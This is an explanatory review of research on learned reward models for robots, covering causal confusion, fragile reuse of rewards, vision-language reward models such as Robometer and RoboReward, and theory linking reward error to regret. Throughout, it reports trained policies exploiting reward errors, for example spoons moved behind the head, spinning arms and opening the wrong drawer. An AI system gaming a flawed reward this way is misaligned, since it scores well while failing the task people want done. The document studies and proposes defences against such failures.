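| Task | Preference accuracy | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
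| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

Overfitting does not explain these failures, because accuracy on the test comparisons was close to accuracy on the training comparisons. Failure to optimize the learned reward does not explain them either, because the failing policy had a higher learned return than the good policy on all three tasks, as the last column shows. In reaching, the failing policy collected a learned return of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so a better search would not have led to the good policy.

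The same check gave a different result for the half-cheetah. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward scored the policy trained on the true reward at 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward at 191, so the failure came from policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

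In the feeding task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 89% to 96% to 98%, and success from 6% to 44% to 60%. In the reaching task, success never exceeded 10%. The largest reaching dataset gave the highest accuracy but by far the worst true return, −42.7 compared with −11.9 for the middle-sized one.

The data also cover less behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 comparisons all use the same 324 attempts, which come from one expert with some share of random actions. If each noise level supplied equally many attempts, about five in six comparisons paired attempts with different amounts of noise, so a reward model could rank many pairs correctly by detecting clumsy movement. The test attempts came from the same procedure, so the 97% accuracy measures how well the model ranks noisy versions of the expert. A policy in training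 can produce many other kinds of behaviour.

### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. This left the reward model with two ways to explain the labels, as a simplified version with only one dimension shows. Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the head, with negative values in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive values behind it. The true reward penalises distance, and the learned reward uses the signed position:

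$$r_{\text{true}} = -|d| \qquad r_{\text{learned}} = d$$

The true and learned rewards are equal everywhere in front of the face (both are −10 at 10 cm from the mouth and 0 at the mouth), so they rank every pair of frontal attempts identically. At 20 cm behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore gains by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, which is what the robot learned to do.

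The error would barely lower the model's score on a standard test. If one of the 60 test attempts went behind the head, the model could misjudge every pair that includes it and still be 96.7% accurate.

To confirm the explanation, Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward changed with each input at each step of an attempt. A correct reward would rise as the spoon approached the mouth and fall after the spoon passed it, but the learned reward kept rising for almost the whole attempt. Despite this error, the robot still succeeded 60% of the time.

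The reaching robot failed in another way, by folding its arm and spinning at high speed. The reward model correctly scored an ordinary folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm far above both. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the recordings, and the model had learned a small bonus for it. As a made-up example, suppose the bonus is 0.01 per unit of speed and recorded speeds go up to 5. The bonus then adds at most 0.05 to a step's reward and rarely changes a comparison. At a speed of 200, it adds 2 per step and can outweigh everything else. Training a policy can therefore turn a negligible error into the main source of reward.

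Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*: the reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data without making it good. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested for it with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. In the picking task, a standard reward model was 98% accurate on held-out pairs with the usual colours and 54% accurate when the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, and in a pulling task from 100% to 5%. Accuracy well below 50% means the model was mostly choosing by colour.

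Accuracy can therefore reveal a shortcut if the test set separates the shortcut from the real cause, but researchers have to suspect the shortcut in advance to build such a test. Hwang and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding reasons to the comparisons.

High average accuracy can also hide errors on behaviour that the test does include. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. The model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the average. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 10 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures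 rose from 8% of trials before this training to 24% after it.

### What makes the failure worse

Tien and colleagues next varied the inputs, the labels and the network. To measure distribution shift, they compared the state-action pairs in the recordings, with distribution $p$, to those the trained policy produced, with distribution $q$:

$$\text{shift} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q}{p}\right]$$

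This quantity, the symmetric KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. Tien and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish 50 recorded attempts from 50 of the policy's. If the two terms are equal, a shift of 4.7 means the classifier typically favours the right source by odds of about ten to one.

| Change | Task | Shift without the change | Shift with the change |
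|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs | Itch scratching | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Noisy labels | Feeding | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Noisy labels | Reaching, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Noisy labels | Reaching, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Hidden food information | Feeding | 4.7 | 45.7 |

**Irrelevant inputs.** In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force of the action. The model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, which don't directly affect the reward. Tien and colleagues found that removing these inputs greatly improved the policy, and that the policy did worse the more of them they left in. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Deciding which inputs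 to remove also requires knowing what the true reward depends on.

Tien and colleagues tested several imperfect judges. One chose between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made about 2.9% of the labels wrong. Another skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. In both cases, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse.

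In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than a model with 98.5% that had learned from less data, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the worse one. This does not show that higher accuracy generally leads to worse policies, because each result rests on only a few training runs.

Skalse and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry errors help to determine the reward, so the harm from these errors is surprising. But 324 attempts from one expert are far from meeting the proof's conditions.

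In the feeding task, the noisy model went wrong on the behaviour that arose during policy training. Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. On that behaviour, the reward learned from noisy labels was further from the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.164 against 0.130), although it was closer on the recordings (0.136 against 0.165).

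A policy can also fail when the reward model lacks inputs that help determine the true reward. In another version of the feeding task, removing the inputs that track the food cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that lacked the same inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy itself did not need them.

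The 97% success rate with full information is much higher than the 60% in the main experiment. A larger network probably explains the difference, since the main experiment used a small one and, with the largest dataset, performance on the feeding task improved steadily as network size increased.

**Network size.** Larger networks did not consistently help on other data. With the largest reaching dataset, policies first improved as the network grew, then became worse than with the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse. In one case, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the recordings (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour (0.707 against 0.598).

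Policies for the itch-scratching task failed even when the reward model had more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received the history it needed to judge this, namely the tool's previous position and force. Policies improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just occurred, which also cut the measured shift from 15.6 to 8.6. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network tends to learn simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt, and so misses a rule that combines several conditions.

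Tien and colleagues tried two fixes, and both failed. They first subtracted a penalty from the reward when the classifier labelled behaviour as unlike the recordings. The policies performed even worse, apparently because they could now exploit the classifier's mistakes as well. In the second experiment, which they describe as preliminary, they repeatedly added comparisons of the latest policy's attempts and updated the reward. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had success with fresh comparisons.

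### The same method can learn the right goal or the wrong one

When two explanations fit the data equally well, the one the network learns can depend on chance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this in six small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They fitted each reward model to a fixed set of recordings, then trained a policy with new trials, so the policy could behave in ways the recordings didn't show.

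In three of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In a good recording, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water is a reliable sign of success. But a reward model that relies on this sign also rewards an agent for standing still anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the misleading cue is a colour or a position. For example, most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow in training, but keys can be any colour in the test.

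Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring attempts to 10% of the recordings, because people who collect data in the real world avoid damaging failures. The limit also removes many of the examples that could rule out the wrong explanation, such as an agent standing still far from the goal.

On a task where the agent also has to avoid lava, policies trained with the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread to the runs in which the reward model learned the wrong goal. In a separate set of 25 runs, the standard method failed six times.

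Adding comparisons reduced the risk of failure slowly. The standard method started with 300 comparisons, and some runs still failed with 900. With 1,500, its results became as consistent as those of the paper's own method, which ranks selected attempts in a sorted list. The paper's method failed in two of 25 runs, compared with six for the standard method, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

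A reward based on the wrong cue can still produce a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, a 2020 study by Michaud, Gleave and Russell, fitted rewards to the true values in a simple grid world and found that one learned reward relied on a different rule from the true one. When the researchers added a second goal block, this learned reward gave distorted scores, but a policy trained on it still did well. The harm depends on whether training finds a bad behaviour that scores above the good ones. Worst-case theorems show how large the resulting regret can be.

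### Training a fresh policy on an old reward

The reward model and the policy are usually trained together, so a good final policy may show only that the reward worked for that policy at that stage of training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model separately by freezing its final version and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

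Their main experiment used the half-cheetah, with 2,000 scripted comparisons of 50-step clips. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. The original policies did better when they trained for longer, but the fresh policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse.

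In one example with 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the recorded clips showed high-scoring movement, because the policy became good early and supplied most of the clips after that. With 1 million steps, the clips were spread more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that fresh policies do worse with the 8-million-step dataset because they start with random movement and have to pass through the poor and middling stages, where that dataset gives the reward model little guidance. In a small grid world, however, more practice did not make fresh policies worse.

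Another grid world shows more directly how reuse can fail. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original policy mostly stayed there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outside room, and the network's scores for it were largely arbitrary. Some were higher than any score in the inside room. The original policy had learned by gradual trial and seldom went out, but McKinney and colleagues calculated the fresh policy directly from the rewards of all the cells, so it could head for any cell whose score was wrongly high. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

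When the researchers averaged the scores of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The five networks made different errors in the outside room, so averaging lowered the false peaks. The originals performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only the originals would not have revealed the difference between the two rewards.

Reusing a learned reward does not always fail, as Metcalf and colleagues found when they also froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them. For two-legged walking, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the originals, which suggests that the rewards had overfitted to the behaviour they were trained on. For four-legged walking, the new policies sometimes beat the originals when the rewards came from models that also learned to predict the next state.

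A developer who needs only the original policy in its training environment can discard the reward model and may never be affected by these faults. They matter when someone uses the stored reward model to train another robot or try a stronger learning algorithm. The reuse test can expose them beforehand, but it requires a second full training run and some way to judge the new policy.

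## What do robots learn from reward models that read video and instructions?

Most of the reward models described so far score one task and learn from comparisons of recordings of that task. A household robot that plates toast, closes drawers and stacks blocks would need separate comparisons and a separate model for each task. Several research groups now instead train one reward model for many tasks. They start from a pretrained vision-language model and give it a camera recording and a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer".

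Reward models that read video and instructions would be most useful on physical robots, where nobody can look up the true reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboReward* that researchers training these robots either score every attempt by hand or write a reward function and tune it by trial and error. A single training run can involve thousands of attempts, so scoring them by hand takes a lot of work.

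### From a recording to a score

The quickest way to get such a reward model is to use an existing vision-language model without training it further. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes one version, TOPReward, which prompts the model to judge whether a recording shows the task being completed and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

Untrained models make many mistakes in this role. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task and often reported success before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

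Other groups therefore train the vision-language model further on robot recordings. *Dream2Reward* (2026) notes that these models often rely on labels, comparisons, failures or artificial negative examples. The source of the labels also matters for testing, because "accuracy" means agreement with whoever or whatever supplied them.

### How Robometer learns from demonstrations and comparisons

Robometer, built by Liang and colleagues, starts from an open vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It takes eight frames from a recording and, after each one, estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Each estimate uses only the current and earlier frames, so the model can score a robot while the robot is still moving. Given two recordings, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

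Training adds up one loss for each output:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress labels come from successful demonstrations. Frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, so frame 4 of 8 counts as half done whatever the robot has achieved by then. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) criticises such labels because they tie progress to elapsed time and teach a model little about stalling, going backwards or recovering. The success label is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier ones.

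Failed attempts have no progress labels because nobody has recorded how close the robot came at each moment, but Robometer still learns from these attempts through its preference loss. It predicts preferences through a separate output, whereas a Bradley–Terry model computes them from total rewards. Failed attempts can therefore change the progress scores only indirectly, through the parts of the network that the preference and progress outputs share.

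A program constructs all of Robometer's comparisons. It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same instruction and marks the demonstration as better. It also pairs recordings of two different tasks, keeps the instruction from one of them, and gives the mismatched recording a progress score of zero. Finally, it plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the forward version as better. People supplied demonstrations, and some of the source datasets include progress scores, but nobody compared pairs of recordings for Robometer.

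Robometer's training set contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people doing similar tasks. To test reward models, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions and checked how well each model ordered failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In results published in July 2026, Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text) and the four-billion-parameter version of RoboReward scored 0.50. If there were no ties, they put 82% and 75% of pairs in the right order. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its larger dataset accounts for roughly two thirds of its lead.

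Adding comparisons without failed attempts to the training raised the model's score from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding comparisons with failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation between predicted progress and time in successful recordings hardly changed, from 0.93 without comparisons to 0.94 with the full training. A model could get a perfect correlation of 1 by ignoring the images and counting frames.

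Cameras also miss some relevant information. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no access to contact forces or grip stability, so it may not detect a failure until its effects become visible.

### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

RoboReward gives a single score from 1 to 5 for a whole recording. A score of 1 means the final scene shows no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the robot met every requirement.

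Lee and colleagues drew most of their recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations. They gave all of these a 5, so they had to create failures by changing the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, language models might propose "place pepper in the shelf", which the video only partly satisfies, or "clean the pot on the stove", which it does not satisfy. The researchers also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. Another model then checked each new example against the scoring rules.

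Only the recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots on real tasks, came with human scores for natural successes and failures. These recordings make up 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or 16%.

A person checked each of the 2,831 recordings in the test set, confirming or rejecting an existing score rather than choosing their own. The researchers discarded rejected examples, so the test set leaves out cases where the person disagreed with the existing score.

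The table shows the average distance between predicted and correct scores (lower is better) for some of the 22 models in the January 2026 ranking.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
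| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward leads GPT-5 mini overall by only 0.026 points on a five-point scale. The test used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI has since released newer models. RoboReward's lead is larger on the RoboArena recordings, which are the ones that people originally scored. These recordings make up 35% of the test set, but the published averages imply that each source dataset has equal weight, so they count for only about 5% of the overall figure.

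Accuracy also varied between datasets. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, about twice its average.

When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without constructed failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). They conclude that the constructed failures help the model generalise, since RoboArena covers only one type of robot. However, the test failures outside RoboArena come from the same process as the training failures, so part of the improvement may come from learning what constructed failures look like, which would not help with a robot's own mistakes.

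### Training robots on these scores

Lee and colleagues tested on three simulated tasks whether more accurate rewards lead to better policies. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured the error of each version, and used each one to train policies. Accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83. The versions ranged from an untuned model to a fully trained one, so the result doesn't show whether a difference as small as 0.026 matters.

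They then improved an existing policy on a physical robot arm, using different rewards. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly helped. With so few trials, the remaining gap to human rewards (five successes on one task and two on the other) could be due to chance.

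Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on another robot. In about 45 minutes of training, Robometer raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, while the smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because a high score also ended the attempt, the robot received a full reward for the mistake.

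These policies could already do the tasks some of the time. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported much worse results for policies trained from scratch. Across 75 simulated tasks, average success was 4.4% with Robometer and 8.1% with RoboReward, no better than the 8.8% with a reward given only for completing the task. Policies trained with the benchmarks' own rewards averaged 67.0%.

Their own method, RoboStep, reached 49.0%. It divides a task into steps and uses a vision-language model only to decide whether the current step is complete. Within each step, a program calculates the reward from the simulator's record of the scene. Robometer and RoboReward do not receive that record, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from changing the vision-language model's role.

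### Lists or pairs

A vision-language model can also answer comparisons in place of a person, and an ordinary reward model then learns from its answers. People usually compare two clips at a time because ranking more is tiring, but a vision-language model can rank several images in one query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, tests whether these rankings train better robots than pairwise comparisons do.

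The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the items, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \cdots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S(\sigma_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S(\sigma_j)}}$$

If three items score 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring item has a 67% chance of being picked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of being picked next, so this exact ranking has a probability of 49%. With two items, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

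In each training round, GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compared four groups of still images from three simulated tasks. The researchers fitted each ranked list either whole, with the Plackett–Luce formula, or split into pairs, where a list of five gives ten pairs. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, over five runs.

| Labels | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
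|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one query each | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, two queries each | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Lists of 3 / 4 / 5, fitted whole | 74 / 86 / 81 | 40 / 48 / 54 | 22 / 41 / 26 |
| Lists of 3 / 4 / 5, split into pairs | 83 / 84 / 89 | 44 / 52 / 47 | 36 / 45 / 7 |
| Task's own reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

No format was best on every task. Fitting lists whole and splitting them gave notably different results only on the button task with lists of five, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.405). Lists of five contained ten times as many comparisons as single pairs for the same number of queries, but had no consistent benefit. On the door and button tasks, the differences between formats were much smaller than the gap between all of these labels and the task's own reward.

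The tasks were also favourable to the method. The researchers chose them partly because it is easy to see when they are complete, and made the robot transparent so it did not block the view. The vision-language models they tried had trouble with more complex scenes, especially those that involved grasping.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

RoboReward's high scores for handling the wrong object were easy to notice because its robot performed worse than Robometer's. CriticHack, the October 2026 drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, showed that the same error can go unnoticed while a robot's success rate rises.

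The cabinet's upper drawer was already partly open when each attempt began. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An attempt that missed this target and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further counted as a wrong-drawer failure. These outcomes were determined from the simulator's record of drawer positions, while Robometer received only eight camera frames. The reward for the whole attempt was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

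The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 new attempts. The table shows the change in each rate in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward used for training | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
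| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of four. Wrong-drawer failures increased in all five runs. With three further runs for each reward, the rate of these failures was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measure (95% interval about 5 to 12 points).

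The published recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In recordings from a related experiment, 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

The problem also appeared on a physical cabinet, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials per condition with policies trained only in simulation. The wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

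The researchers scored the same simulated recordings again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to about 0.01, so the type of task mattered. But with "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than recordings of it opening the top one (0.60). RoboReward made the same mistake. Robometer's training may explain this, because its mismatched instructions come from different tasks, and a model can often recognise such a mismatch without telling two drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

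### Why both outcomes became more common

The feeding robot's reward was misleading behind the head, an area that almost none of the recordings covered. The drawer robot already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so it could exploit its reward by doing this more often, without learning any new behaviour.

A standard formula shows when that happens. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy then produces each attempt $\tau$ with a probability proportional to

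$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both above the overall average of 0.32. The overall average was low because the other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress, made up 69% of attempts and averaged about 0.18.

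In a simplified calculation where every attempt gets the average score for its outcome and $\beta$ is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 29% of attempts, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 48%. Successes score highest, but wrong-drawer failures also become more common.

Using the actual spread of scores, Luo and colleagues calculated that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Some of the difference may arise because training can produce new behaviour, while the formula accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs.

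Heavier optimisation can have a different effect, because the highest scores come to dominate. A more restricted experiment limited training to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the robot's movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer who tracked the success rate would notice this drop, but not the milder problem in the main experiment.

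### Testing a reward before training on it

Developers can use the same reasoning to test a reward model without training a policy on it. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The test needs between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

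Which attempts a failure could replace depended on the task. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt. Luo and colleagues also studied a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the correct cube, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes.

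Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. When a near-red decoy occupied that position, it gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. They predicted no increase in two other setups. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped, and they also disappeared when training mixed near-red and blue decoys.

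The swapped case shows why the comparison group matters. In that case, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two, as the drawer test did, would have given a false alarm.

The test was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. But all nine involved the same kind of failure across only two tasks. The test also works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

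### Repairing the reward by re-rendering the frames

When the robot moves the upper drawer instead of the one named in the instruction, the attempt gets a high score because the images show a drawer moving. Luo and colleagues removed this movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position and left the robot and the named objects as they were. It then rendered the eight frames again, and Robometer scored the new images.

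With the repaired reward, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In policies trained on these scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the physical robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

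Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. Training the drawer policy on a cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced its successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would also fail on tasks where the robot has to move an object the instruction doesn't mention. For example, if a robot lifts an unmentioned lid to put corn in a pot, the re-rendered frames would show the lid back on the pot, hiding the corn.

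## How much harm can a small reward error do?

The feeding robot and the drawer robot were both trained with reward models that got most comparisons right, and both learned failures that those models rewarded. Such experiments show that a small error can do harm, but not how small an error must be to rule out harm. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this question mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They use the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model that has a low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret.

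### When a low error guarantees a good policy

The theory measures the error of a reward model one step at a time. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the training data that consists of action $a$ in state $s$. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri defines the average error as

$$\text{error}(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)|}{\text{range}\, r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, and $\text{range}\, r$ is the gap between its highest and lowest values. An error of 0.01 means the reward model is off by 1% of that gap on average. The theory also rescales regret so that the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

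A data distribution is *safe*, for a chosen error limit $\varepsilon$ and regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a regret below $L$. This definition is demanding because a single reward model within the error limit that leads to a regret of $L$ or more makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. The definition also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned return.

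Fluri and colleagues first prove a positive result. If the data include every possible state-action pair, then for any regret limit above zero there is some $\varepsilon$ small enough to make the distribution safe. They also show how small is small enough:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\, J}{\text{range}\, r} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

The term $\min D(s,a)$ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. It matters because the whole error may fall on that one pair. If the pair makes up a millionth of the data, the reward there can be wrong by a million times the average error. The discount factor $\gamma$ matters because a policy that stays at the misjudged pair collects the error at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step error. The term $\text{range}\, J$ is the gap between the highest and lowest true return any policy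 can achieve, and it converts the result to the rescaled measure of regret.

Suppose a task has a million state-action pairs, all equally common in the data, and the developer wants a regret below 0.1. The returns can differ by at most $\text{range}\, r/(1-\gamma)$, so the first two factors multiply to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The guarantee then needs

$$\varepsilon < 0.71 \times 0.000001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00000007$$

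which is about 7 in 100 million. All of this error could sit on a single pair, where it would amount to 7% of the reward range.

Most tasks are less favourable. If a robot can earn a reward at only one step of each attempt, the returns differ by no more than the rewards do, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit falls to about 7 in 10 billion. A million pairs is also small for a robot, since an arm with six joints and only ten positions per joint has a million configurations. Real recordings don't cover these evenly, and one missing pair reduces the limit to zero.

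Fluri and colleagues prove that their bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible, so a better proof could not make the guarantee much stronger. For this reason, the post describes the guarantee as "rather useless in practice".

### One rare behaviour is enough

Developers usually can't choose the error limit to suit the rarest state-action pair. They train the reward model until its error stops falling and must accept the error that remains. For a fixed error limit $\varepsilon$, Fluri and colleagues prove that a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the pairs it visits make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data.

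The proof constructs a reward model that is wrong only on the pairs a bad policy visits. Suppose the toast robot's true reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step. One bad policy sweeps the toast off the table from its first movement and has a regret of 0.9. The pairs it visits make up 0.1% of the data. The constructed reward model matches the true reward on the other 99.9% and gives the highest reward, 1, to everything the bad policy does.

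The model's average error is at most 0.001, because it is wrong by at most 1 on 0.1% of the data. But the bad policy now collects a reward of 1 at every step, and no policy can collect more. Training that maximises this reward can therefore end with a regret of 0.9.

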